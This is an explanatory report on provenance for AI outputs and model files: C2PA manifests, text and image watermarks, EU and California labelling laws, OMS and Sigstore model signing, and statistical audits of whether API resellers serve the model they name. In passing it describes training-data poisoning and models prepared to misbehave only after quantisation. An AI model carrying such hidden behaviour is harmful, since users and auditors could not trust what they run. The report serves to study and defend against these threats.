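### Recovering a lost manifest through a watermark

The main proposal for dealing with stripped metadata is a watermark that leads a validator to a stored copy of the manifest. The generator adds the watermark when it signs the picture. The NSA and its partner agencies describe a version called Durable Content Credentials, which also uses fingerprint matching. A fingerprint summarizes how a picture looks. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the file, so software can search a database for the closest match.

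Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study by Young and colleagues, argues that linking a watermark to a securely signed manifest extends high-confidence validation to many more images, recordings and videos, because the provenance survives if the metadata is lost. The researchers do not think fingerprints can support the same confidence.

Combining the two methods makes sense because each compensates for the other's weakness. A manifest is easily lost, while watermark detection, as The Decoder notes in its report on the same research, is probabilistic and can produce false alarms and misses. When they are combined, the watermark is used only to find the manifest, which the signature then authenticates. The recovered manifest still describes the original file, however. A compressed copy will not match the original's hash, so the validator or the reader has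 to judge whether the two pictures are the same. A valid manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other, as in the images that Nemecek and colleagues produced.

A watermark that only flags a picture as synthetic provides less information than one that links to a stored manifest. Someone has to keep these manifests available for as long as the pictures circulate, which may be decades for a news image.

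### RAND's warning about overpromising

In June 2025 the policy research organisation RAND published the commentary *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. According to Rubinlake's summary, it warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver.

C2PA does not appear to have answered RAND directly, but its explainer already concedes a good deal. *A Critical Look at C2PA*, on yumechi.jp, quotes a passage in which C2PA disclaims any judgement about whether provenance data is true. The World Privacy Forum points out that missing C2PA metadata can itself count against a file, which would be unfair to a picture if a platform had stripped its metadata.

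The promotional material is worded less carefully than the specification. The Content Authenticity Initiative looks forward to a future in which verifiable context defends truth, and says the conformance programme ensures that implementations "behave consistently and predictably". Three months later, Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's. Golaszewski and colleagues, for their own reasons, also thought it premature to rely on the standard. RAND's warning seems fair as a criticism of how supporters describe Content Credentials, but less fair as a criticism of the specification, which makes much more modest claims.

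### Why plain text has no dependable carrier

Language models mostly produce text, which is much harder to label than a picture. A JPEG file can store a manifest beside the image data, but a paragraph copied from a chatbot into an email carries only its characters. Rubinlake notes that version 2.4 of the C2PA standard supports manifests in web pages, Markdown documents and even unstructured text. This may help a publisher who distributes a finished document, but a reader who copies one paragraph will usually leave the manifest behind, and correcting a single comma breaks the hash.

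C2PA also permits a detached manifest, stored in a separate file or online. This could work between an AI service and a paying customer, because the service can send a signature with each answer and the customer's program can store both. It does not help someone who finds a copied paragraph on a website and has no way to locate its manifest.

A watermark can provide that lead in an image, but text has less room for one. Software can slightly shift an image's millions of pixel values without anyone noticing, whereas any change to a text alters its characters. Text watermarks therefore usually work through word choice. A model often has several plausible next words, and a secret rule makes it slightly more likely to choose some of them. A detector with the rule counts the favoured words and checks whether there are more than chance would explain. Short answers have too few words for a reliable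 count, and an answer with only one correct wording, such as a date, leaves no choice to bias. Ordinary rewriting also gradually removes the signal by replacing the words that carried it.

Goedecke argues that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* is less categorical, but also cites the limits of watermarks as a reason to look for additional methods. Anthropic nevertheless introduced a watermark for AI-generated text in August 2026, in response to the EU's code of practice. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, objects that a label recording only that someone used AI does not distinguish a non-native speaker who wanted help with English from someone who set out to deceive.

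### What the EU and California require

Until August 2026, most labelling was voluntary. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the publication's March results showed voluntary labelling commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and according to Indicator, every provider offering products in the EU had until 2 December to make its content detectable in some way. The 82 companies that signed the relevant section of an accompanying code of practice also agreed to provide a public detector, which goes beyond the Act's requirements. Goedecke describes the accepted forms of marking as a watermark or digitally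 signed metadata. C2PA is the best-known example of signed metadata.

California's Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It generally applies to providers with at least 1 million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in their output. As far as feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. According to Katz (2026), large platforms must not strip provenance data from 2027, and duties for camera makers follow later. Katz calls the two laws the best chance of telling what is real, though he works for Encypher, a company that sells provenance technology. The ban on stripping at least addresses the failure found in the platform tests.

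Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies whose traffic exceeded California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio generator Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from the company's own generator. Detecting its own images is the easiest case for a company, since it knows how it marks them.

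WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but worries about what else provenance records might reveal. Masnick recounts its example of a documentary maker whose editing software asked for her name, email address and country during installation. If she later sends journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, the record might identify her. Information about the user or the prompt could create this danger, but more precise information about the model would not.

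Neither law requires proof of a model's identity. Under Article 50, a provider can comply with a mark that shows only that the content is artificial. California's Act comes closer because it requires the system's name and version, but the provider supplies both, and the Act does not require a hash of the weights or an outside check that the named version generated the content. The Act also doesn't cover text, so a company that sells a language model's answers does not have to attach even a name and version to them.

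## C2PA's guidance for models, datasets and outputs

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* goes further than the EU and California, which require at most a name and a version. It describes how a developer can attach signed manifests to a training dataset, a finished model and its outputs, and link each manifest to the one before it. Someone could then follow the links from a generated picture back to the training data.

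C2PA's main concern in the guidance is poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, the software or the model so that the model later gives wrong results. For example, an attacker could alter a face-recognition system to log on to a computer as somebody else. A signed hash is a good defence when someone else tampers with a file after an honest developer has finished it. But in the three questions about AI models, the developer or provider who signs the file is usually the one with a reason to cheat.

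### Credentials for datasets, models and outputs

If a dataset is a single file, its credential needs only one hash. For a larger collection, C2PA suggests a list of addresses with a hash for each file. Datasets usually consist of text or binary files that have no place for a manifest, so the manifest goes into a separate "sidecar" file. C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, testing and evaluation data, because an attacker can damage a model by changing how the data is divided, or even the order of the data during training. The worked example uses files from the company Metaphysic, with one video in each of the three groups.

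Real datasets are much larger. C2PA says a language model's training set may contain trillions of items. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a list of hashes for one trillion items would take up 32 terabytes, not counting the addresses. A developer can instead pack many items into one file and hash the file, but a mismatch then shows only that something in the file has changed, not which item.

A model's credential states the model's type, such as its software framework, and gives the address and hash of each file. Large models usually come as many files, and C2PA allows either one manifest for all of them or one for each. A model's manifest can list the training dataset as an ingredient, just as a cropped photograph's manifest lists the original.

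C2PA's example is a model for marking brain tumours, with one file for the architecture, one for the weights and one for the training data. The example gives all three the same hash, which is practically impossible for different files. An alternative version of the manifest specifies SHA-1, a hash function cryptographers no longer consider secure. The values are presumably placeholders, but they suggest nobody has run the example through a validator.

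The developer can add other details, such as the training settings, the tools and the security of the training environment. C2PA also envisages linking to a model card, in which the developer describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one it describes. Signing the card would establish its author and wording, but not that the model matches the description. C2PA also permits an attestation of the software and devices that created the model, which could be better evidence because it would not rest on the developer's word alone.

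The output's credential resembles an image generator's manifest and can likewise include the prompt, but it has a separate source type for results that are not media. It can also describe the environment the model ran in. It can list the model as an ingredient, so that a validator can check the model's own credential too. C2PA says this gives the reader more assurance that the output is trustworthy.

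### One chain from dataset to answer

Suppose a laboratory assembles a dataset of files *d*₁ to *d*ₙ and trains a base model with weights *w* on it. A second company fine-tunes that model on legal questions, using data *e*, to produce weights *v*. It then sells the model's answers, and a customer who asks question *x* receives answer *y*. If everyone follows C2PA's guidance, the chain has four signed records, leaving aside timestamps and descriptions.

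| Record | Signer | Hashes in the record | What the signer only states |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D*, dataset | Laboratory | H(*d*₁), …, H(*d*ₙ) | These files are the whole dataset |
| *B*, base model | Laboratory | H(*w*), H(*D*) | Training on the dataset produced *w* |
| *F*, fine-tuned model | Company | H(*v*), H(*B*), H(*e*) | Fine-tuning *w* on *e* produced *v* |
| *A*, answer | Company | H(*y*), H(*x*), H(*F*) | Running *v* on *x* produced *y* |

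The hashes make the history hard to rewrite. If somebody changes one byte of *d*₁, it no longer matches the hash in *D*. If the laboratory then issues a new *D* to fit, the new *D* does not match the hash in *B*, and a new *B* would not match the hash in *F*. The laboratory cannot issue a new *F*, because it does not have the company's key.

But a customer mostly wants to know whether the statements in the last column are true, that is, whether *w* = Train(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), *v* = Tune(*w*, *e*) and *y* = Run(*v*, *x*). The hashes don't depend on whether these equations hold. If *w* had come from a different training run, or *y* from a different model, a validator would report the same result. The chain shows that the laboratory and the company made linked statements about fixed files, but the only evidence for the links is their word.

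In its July 2026 white paper on synthetic content, C2PA says that listing a training dataset this way enables a "verifiable, hash-bound association" between a generated item and the training corpus. That association does hold between the records, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that somebody can verify the training itself. Elsewhere, C2PA describes the inputs to a model as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation", which is more accurate and would describe the training data better too.

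Proving that something was left out of a dataset is even harder. In version 2.2 of the specification, C2PA acknowledges that a hashed collection need not include every file in a folder, and that an adversary could therefore "add files without invalidating the binding". A signed list of the files a developer used for training cannot show that the developer used no others, so it cannot prove that copyrighted books or a benchmark's test questions were left out.

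C2PA also suggests that statistical analysis of the training, test and evaluation sets could prove that nobody had cherry-picked them. The analyst would need the data itself, not just the hashes, and could learn nothing about files the developer had left off the list.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification requires a validator to retrieve every file in a collection and recompute its hash, and to reject the manifest if any file is missing. Most large developers keep their training data private, so an outsider could not fully validate the credentials of those datasets. The signed hashes would still let an auditor or court that later obtained the files check that they were the ones the developer had listed.

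### Links that somebody can check

Some of the stated links are easier to check than others. C2PA's guidance covers datasets that developers compress to save storage, with the compressed file as an ingredient of the full one. Anyone who has the compressed file can check this link without relying on the signer's honesty, by unpacking the file and comparing hashes. Someone with the original weights and the same program can also check quantisation by repeating it, if the method gives the same result each time. Repeating a large training run is far more expensive and may not reproduce the same bytes.

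LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter, that works only alongside a base model. C2PA notes that an adapter is not practically usable with a model of a different architecture. Someone who has both the adapter and the claimed base model can therefore rule out some false claims by loading them together, though another model with the same architecture might also fit.

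C2PA offers two ways to describe the output of a model with an adapter. The manifest can list the adapter as the model and the base model as one of the adapter's ingredients, or it can list both as an ensemble, meaning several models that produce an output together. The same picture could therefore have two different, correct histories. C2PA has not yet published guidance on how to represent ensembles, so software that compares histories would have to recognise both forms.

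When different parties sign successive links, the earlier signer does not confirm the later one's statement. In the example, only the company says that its model descends from the laboratory's. It could name a well-regarded base model it had not used, or leave out one it had. Nobody could detect this by eye, whereas they might notice that a photograph had been cropped.

The chain could still be very useful to people who are honest about their sources. C2PA recommends credentials for intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. If someone later finds poisoned files in a dataset, everyone whose model's credentials list that dataset can learn that their model may be affected. C2PA set out to address this kind of attack, and honest developers have good reason to keep the list of ingredients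 complete.

### Versions 2.3 and 2.4, and the shortage of users

C2PA's guidance for version 2.3 repeats its guidance for version 2.2 almost word for word, including the faulty example. The new features C2PA announced for version 2.3 included live video and plain text documents but nothing specific to AI models.

Version 2.4 changed more. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) presents its AI disclosure assertion as a way to capture "model provenance", though the assertion does not have to identify particular weights. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026) defines the assertion for Google's software. The only compulsory field is the model's type, and the examples given for it are the file format ONNX and the software library Flax. A company could apparently meet the minimum requirement by naming its model's file format.

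The standard has also begun to accommodate model files. A small open-source library, c2pa-ml, writes manifests into three common formats: ONNX, SafeTensors and GGUF. It puts the manifest in the file's metadata and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still loads normally. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa-ml 0.1.0*, the documentation for the first release, C2PA's specification defined no embedding method for such files. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa-ml 0.2.0*, ONNX and SafeTensors now each have a binding clause in the specification. Version 2.3 of the specification doesn't list either format as embeddable, so the clauses were presumably added in version 2.4.

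The standard still does not specify which bytes to skip when hashing a GGUF file, a format people often use for quantised models that run on their own computers. Such a rule is necessary because a manifest inside a file cannot contain a hash of the whole file, since adding the manifest changes the bytes. The library can put a manifest into a GGUF file, but there is no standard way to check that the manifest belongs to that file. A sidecar manifest avoids the problem, though it is easier to lose.

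The library leaves creating and checking signatures to C2PA's official software kit. Its "verify" function reports only whether a file contains a manifest. Another library, Atlas, can sign and verify records for models, datasets and training. Lib.rs' *Atlas C2PA Library* (2025) lists its 2025 releases.

No major AI developer appears to publish C2PA credentials for its models or training datasets. Developers who want to sign model files can also choose a rival format based on the signing system Sigstore. A developer that sells only access to its models has little reason to sign files that its customers will never receive. A record attached to each answer would be more useful to those customers.

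### An Internet-Draft for signing every answer

Sharif (2026) proposes this in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, who works at the London firm CyberSecAI, marked the draft as intended for the standards track, but this does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expired after six months, on 2 October.

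Sharif's chain has five signed records, each containing a hash of the one before:

- **Training data:** a single hash that covers every document, with statements about licences and screening for poisoned files.
- **Weights:** a hash of the weights, or of each layer.
- **Quantisation, if any:** hashes of the original and smaller versions, with the size of the errors in each layer.
- **Deployment:** a link between the weights on a particular service and the key that will sign its answers.
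- **Answer:** hashes of the answer, the weights and, optionally, the prompt, with the time and a number that the service uses only once.

Sharif uses a Merkle tree for the training data. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until one value remains. C2PA already uses such trees for video, but its collection format is a plain list. The draft's example has 15 million documents, whose hashes would take up 480 megabytes as a list. With a tree, the developer publishes only the final 32-byte value. To show that a particular document was in the collection, the developer supplies about 24 other hashes, which total less than a kilobyte and reveal none of the other documents.

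This would help an author whose book a developer admits using, but it would not help a developer prove that a book was absent. Even if the developer published all 15 million hashes, a copy of the book with one extra space would have a different hash from the author's copy.

Sharif lists false claims about data quality and licensing among the threats, and describes the problem as claims without cryptographic proof. But in the draft's example, the developer records that all the documents are licensed and that screening flagged none of them, and the signature does not prove either claim.

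The quantisation record is more informative than C2PA's equivalent because it also identifies the program used, so someone with the original weights could try to repeat the step. As Sharif suggests, unusually large errors in a layer may be a sign of tampering. But the errors measure how much the weights changed, not the model's behaviour, so small errors would not rule out the poisoned quantised models that Sharif cites as a motive for the draft.

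### What a signed answer would prove

When a customer sends a prompt, the service would generate the answer, sign the record and return the signature with the text. If the text arrives gradually, as in most chatbots, the signature would come at the end. The customer's software would then fetch the provider's public keys, rebuild the record and check the signature, the time and the single-use number. It could also compare the hash of the weights with a known version, but this is optional. Sharif's draft still needs work here, because two fields in the signed record, the model's version and the deployment's identifier, are missing from the data sent with the answer, so the customer would have to find them elsewhere.

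The key system has one clear advantage over C2PA's. To check any answer, the customer needs the provider's current list of keys, and the provider removes compromised keys from it. Software that fetches the list each time cannot skip the revocation check the way the validators in the Nikon case did.

The same system makes old answers harder to verify. Sharif recommends that providers replace signing keys at least monthly and remove each old key after a further 30 days, keeping it only in their own archives. Sharif also says a provider could not deny having given a signed answer. But a customer who disputes an answer a year later would need a trustworthy copy of the old key, and might have to get it from the provider they are in dispute with.

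The more serious problem is that the provider controls all the keys. A long-lived root key certifies the keys for models, which certify the keys for answers. Sharif warns that an attacker who obtained the root key could forge the entire chain. The provider already has that key, and the draft's security section does not consider a dishonest provider. A company that secretly served a cheaper model could sign its answers with the hash of the expensive one, and the customer's checks would all succeed. The main deterrent would be the risk of later exposure.

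The deployment record has a field for evidence from the hardware, which could limit what the provider can claim. But none of Sharif's nine steps for checking the full chain includes examining that evidence. An auditor who followed them would verify all of the provider's statements but not the hardware evidence, which is the only statement that doesn't come from the provider.

Two services can run identical weights and behave quite differently, so even an accurate hash of the weights is not enough to determine an answer. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model from a deployment of it, which also includes the operator's instructions and access to certain tools. Sharif's record includes a hash of the prompt but has no separate field for the operator's instructions.

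Signed answers would be most useful when someone other than the developer, such as a reseller, sells access to the developer's model. If the developer signs each answer together with the prompt, the reseller cannot pass off another model's answer as the developer's, because it does not have the developer's key. This works less well if the reseller adds its own instructions to the prompt, because the hash will then not match what the customer typed. The customer will need to see the added text to check the signature.

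## Signed model files at NVIDIA and Kaggle

Sharif's signed answers exist only as a draft, but several companies already sign the model files they release. NVIDIA and IBM use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They pointed out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. The files often pass through a hub, a website where developers share models, and nothing there showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained.

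### From a folder of files to one signature

A downloadable model is usually a folder. It contains the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The signing program hashes each file *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, lists the hashes in a manifest beside the file names, and signs the manifest:

manifest = ((name₁, H(*f*₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(*f*ₙ))), signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

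*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes putting the manifest and signature in a separate file. This leaves the model's files unchanged, so the method works for any format and avoids C2PA's problem of deciding which bytes of a GGUF file to skip.

The recipient's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, recommends doing this right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. A program can hash portions of very large files separately.

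Signing each file on its own would be simpler but less safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that users could then combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together. A signature over the whole list of files prevents this.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

Google (2025) observed that the average developer doesn't want to manage signing keys and replace them when they leak. OMS accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a signing service that eliminates long-lived keys.

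The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, or an automated training job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log from which nobody can remove entries undetected. The log entry also lets people verify the signature after the certificate expires.

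An intruder who took over the developer's account could still sign a model in the developer's name. But a recipient's software accepts a Sigstore signature only if it is in the log, so the intruder would have to leave a public record. The developer could then spot an entry that matched none of its releases. However, the log exposes the misuse only to someone watching for that identity, and customers may already have downloaded the model by then. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it says the log stops a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's own.

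The log also doesn't record which site supplied a file, only who signed it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the right bytes.

### One changed byte and a quantised copy

Suppose a laboratory signs a model called Heron, which has three files. Later, one person changes one byte of the weights, and another makes an 8-bit copy in good faith. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

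| File | Signed original | One byte changed | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 7c1e | 7c1e | 90ab |
| Tokenizer | e24d | e24d | e24d |
| Weights | 5b09 | c3f7 | 1d62 |
| Check against the laboratory's signature | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The quantised copy's configuration file also has a new hash, because it records the lower precision. The recipient can see which files differ, but not why. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 and then deleted its configuration file, and the next check reported a signature mismatch.

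The Coalition for Secure AI says that anyone who quantises or fine-tunes a model must give the result a new signature. The quantised copy of Heron would then carry the signature of whoever made it, who may have no connection with the laboratory, although most users would still say they were running Heron.

The signature therefore identifies a model only by its bytes, not by how it behaves. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantised a model on two kinds of processor and found that one part of the weights had different stored codes but identical numerical values. A hash check would reject one of these files as an altered copy of the other, although the weights are mathematically the same. When quantisation does change the weights, the hashes don't show how much the model's answers will differ.

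### Can somebody else rebuild the copy?

People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies, usually made by a third party. If the third party signs its copy, the signature shows who made it but not that it came from the laboratory's weights. To confirm that it came from those weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get the same bytes. Software developers already check programs this way. In continuous tests of one version of the Debian operating system, more than 96 per cent of the packages were identical when rebuilt.

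Liu and Tsai looked for the information needed to do the same with models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the model hub, and found 198 with usable weight files. None recorded enough to pass their test. Up to 148 had obtainable source weights and calibration data (statistics that show the quantiser which weights matter most), but all 198 lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type. The GGUF format has no field for this.

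The environment matters because the quantiser searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The difference can change which scale the search selects, and therefore which bytes the program stores.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and the published information was enough for only one. With the right compiler setting and, where necessary, the publisher's exact choice of precision for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor. Switching off the combined operation removed most of the differences between processor types and had no clear effect on quality in the one model they tested. In September 2026, llama.cpp, the quantisation program they studied, still did not switch it off by default.

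The figure of 0 out of 198 therefore overstates the problem. It measures what publishers write down, and Liu and Tsai found at least three files that a verifier could rebuild by guessing the environment. Better records would solve much of the problem, but publishers would also have to supply the calibration data file, because the researchers could not recreate one model's file exactly, even from the same text.

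Even a rebuild that matches the copy byte for byte would not show that the copy is safe. Earlier researchers had prepared full-precision models that misbehave only after quantisation, and a correct rebuild of such a model would also match.

### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signer can make about a model:

- **Integrity:** this model has this hash.
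- **Provenance:** this model came from this process and these inputs.
- **Property:** this model has some quality, such as a particular score on a test.

Each claim includes its author's identity. The recipient first decides whether to trust that identity and then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the recipient can trust its author less in future. C2PA maintains a central list of trusted authorities, whereas the coalition lets each organisation decide whom to trust. For example, a bank could accept a laboratory's hashes but still require test results from somebody else.

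The coalition also writes that if the signature is valid, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation". This is reasonable for integrity, because the recipient recomputes the hashes. A recipient with the weights can also repeat a public test. But the recipient has to take the signer's word for a provenance claim about training, as in C2PA's chain. OMS signatures so far cover only integrity, though they have an optional section that may later hold other information.

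The coalition also promises, oddly, that signing tools make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. A signature would more likely help the person suing, by showing that the faulty file came from the producer.

The coalition recommends OMS over the alternatives, including C2PA manifests, which it says do more than model signing requires. The recommendation is not independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google, one of the paper's editors, also chairs OpenSSF's model-signing project.

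### NVIDIA, Kaggle and IBM

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company calls itself the first major hub to do so. It signs each version just before publication and displays a "Signed" badge. Users can check the signature with OpenSSF's software and NVIDIA's certificate.

NVIDIA's example of the badge is on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The certificate is NVIDIA's, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published those bytes, but users have to rely on NVIDIA for the claim that they came from Meta. A signature added at publication also can't reveal changes an insider made between training and publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at both points.

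The work at Kaggle, Google's hub, was less advanced. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the team "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but describes an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, an author uploads a model as usual and the hub signs it automatically through Sigstore, using the author's Kaggle identity. The hub then checks the signature and shows the result, and Sigstore's log keeps a record. Authors have almost nothing to learn, but the signature only connects the model to an account. OpenSSF says users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but that is true only if Kaggle controls who can sign for Meta.

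IBM announced signatures for all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) dates the release to early October 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "experimental". Models up to Granite 4.2 have Sigstore signatures tied to an IBM email address, but from version 5.0 IBM uses a conventional certificate from DigiCert. IBM gives no reason for the change. According to Red Hat's account of the format, only signatures made through Sigstore come with an entry in the public log, so misuse of IBM's new signing key could be harder to notice.

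### Hugging Face and the missing counts

IBM didn't need Hugging Face's help to publish signatures, since a signature is just another file in the repository. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced support for OMS. Google (2023) said it was working to have hubs put badges on signed models, and Red Hat was still hoping for integration with Hugging Face in April 2025.

Hugging Face already let developers sign "commits", the recorded changes to a repository, but few did. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits made on the site in 2023 and found about 1,240 signatures, of which the site marked only 296 as valid. Commit signing is a different system from OMS, and the data are from 2023, so these figures don't show how many models have signatures today.

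They also compared signing across four sites. Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, had them on 97.1 per cent of its files that year. Publicity about cyberattacks had no measurable effect on signing at any of the four. If models follow the same pattern, a signing requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing far more than further warnings about tampering.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of signed models across the main hubs, or of users who check the signatures. NVIDIA's announcement gives neither number for its catalogue. DepScope's *model-signing*, an entry in a software tracker, lists 1,584 weekly downloads of OpenSSF's tool. That number is small, but it is poor evidence of how much the tool is used, because one company can download it many times or install it once and check thousands of models. Red Hat's version was still labelled "Tech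 Preview" in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. Such clusters can check the signatures on ordinary software before starting it, but they often download the model after those checks are over. Kliukovkin found that producers sign models but that enforcing the signatures at this stage "remains manual".

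Extra computing time is a weak reason not to check signatures. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Kliukovkin has proposed building signature checks into KServe's download step, so that operators wouldn't have to run them by hand. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. The checks would confirm which files reached the server, but not which weights the server then used.

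## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Customers who reach a model through an API receive no files to hash, and the answers normally carry no signature. If they suspect model substitution, where the provider serves a different or cheaper version than the one it names, they have to judge from the answers. One answer is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same model can answer a prompt in several ways, and a cheaper model often gives an answer that the expensive one could have given.

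An auditor therefore compares many answers. For a prompt *x*, the advertised model gives each possible answer *y* with some probability P(*y* | *x*). The endpoint under test, which is the address where a service offers one model, gives it with probability Q(*y* | *x*). The auditor can't see either distribution but can sample from both by sending the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference copy of the model. If the service is honest, P and Q are the same. If it sends a fraction ε of requests to a substitute whose answers follow the distribution R, then:

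Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

The test's false-alarm rate is the share of endpoints serving the named model that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of endpoints serving a different model that it passes. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5 per cent. The miss rate then depends on how much the two models differ and how many answers the auditor collects.

### A two-sample test with invented numbers

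Suppose an auditor asks a developer's official API 100 times to choose heads or tails, and it returns heads 70 times. (Real models have such biases because they are poor at choosing randomly.) A reseller's endpoint for the same model returns heads 50 times.

To find out whether luck could explain the gap of 20, the auditor shuffles all 200 answers, deals them into two piles of 100 and counts the heads in each. Over thousands of deals, the piles differ by 20 or more heads less than 1 per cent of the time, so the two endpoints probably do behave differently. With only 20 requests to each endpoint and the same proportions, 14 heads against 10, about a third of the deals would produce a gap of 4 or more, so the auditor could not tell whether the endpoints behave differently.

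Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the reseller swapped the model for only one request in ten, its share of heads would fall from 70 to 68 per cent. The auditor would need roughly 8,400 requests to each endpoint for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the swap, compared with about 90 if the reseller swapped the model for every request.

### From open weights to closed models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a test of this kind to passages of text. Two long answers are almost never identical, so the test counts the positions at which they contain the same word or word fragment, then checks whether answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantised or watermarked versions of a model 77 per cent of the time.

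"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The tests had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so chance would account for only one or two of the 11. The rest aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a badly implemented setting also changes the answers. But some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different language model's would have.

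Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the researchers could run the reference model themselves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also use an authentic local copy to score the endpoint's answers. For a closed model such as GPT-6, an outsider can compare the endpoint only with the developer's own API.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap test for that situation, similar to the coin example. The auditor sends each of five simple multiple-choice prompts to an endpoint 50 times, compares the answer counts with stored answers from the reference model, and combines the five results. They tried it on all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 models from ten families. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they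 priced. Collecting the 5,000 reference answers cost up to 96 cents per model, but an auditor can reuse them.

For those four models, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time. But that figure averages over 16 cases, only one of which is an honest endpoint, so the false-alarm rate could be up to 8 per cent. The trials used official APIs and the researchers' own servers, so they do not show how often commercial services cheat.

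A greater difficulty is that an endpoint can fail an audit while serving the right model. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed its instructions or settings. An added instruction to answer in lower case made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99 of 100 audits. Services that resell models often add their own instructions, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but, by itself, only weak evidence of substitution.

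### What audits of resellers found

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in some countries, including China and Russia, and many researchers find official prices high. Unofficial resellers sell access to these users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Only one reseller had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the paper was written.

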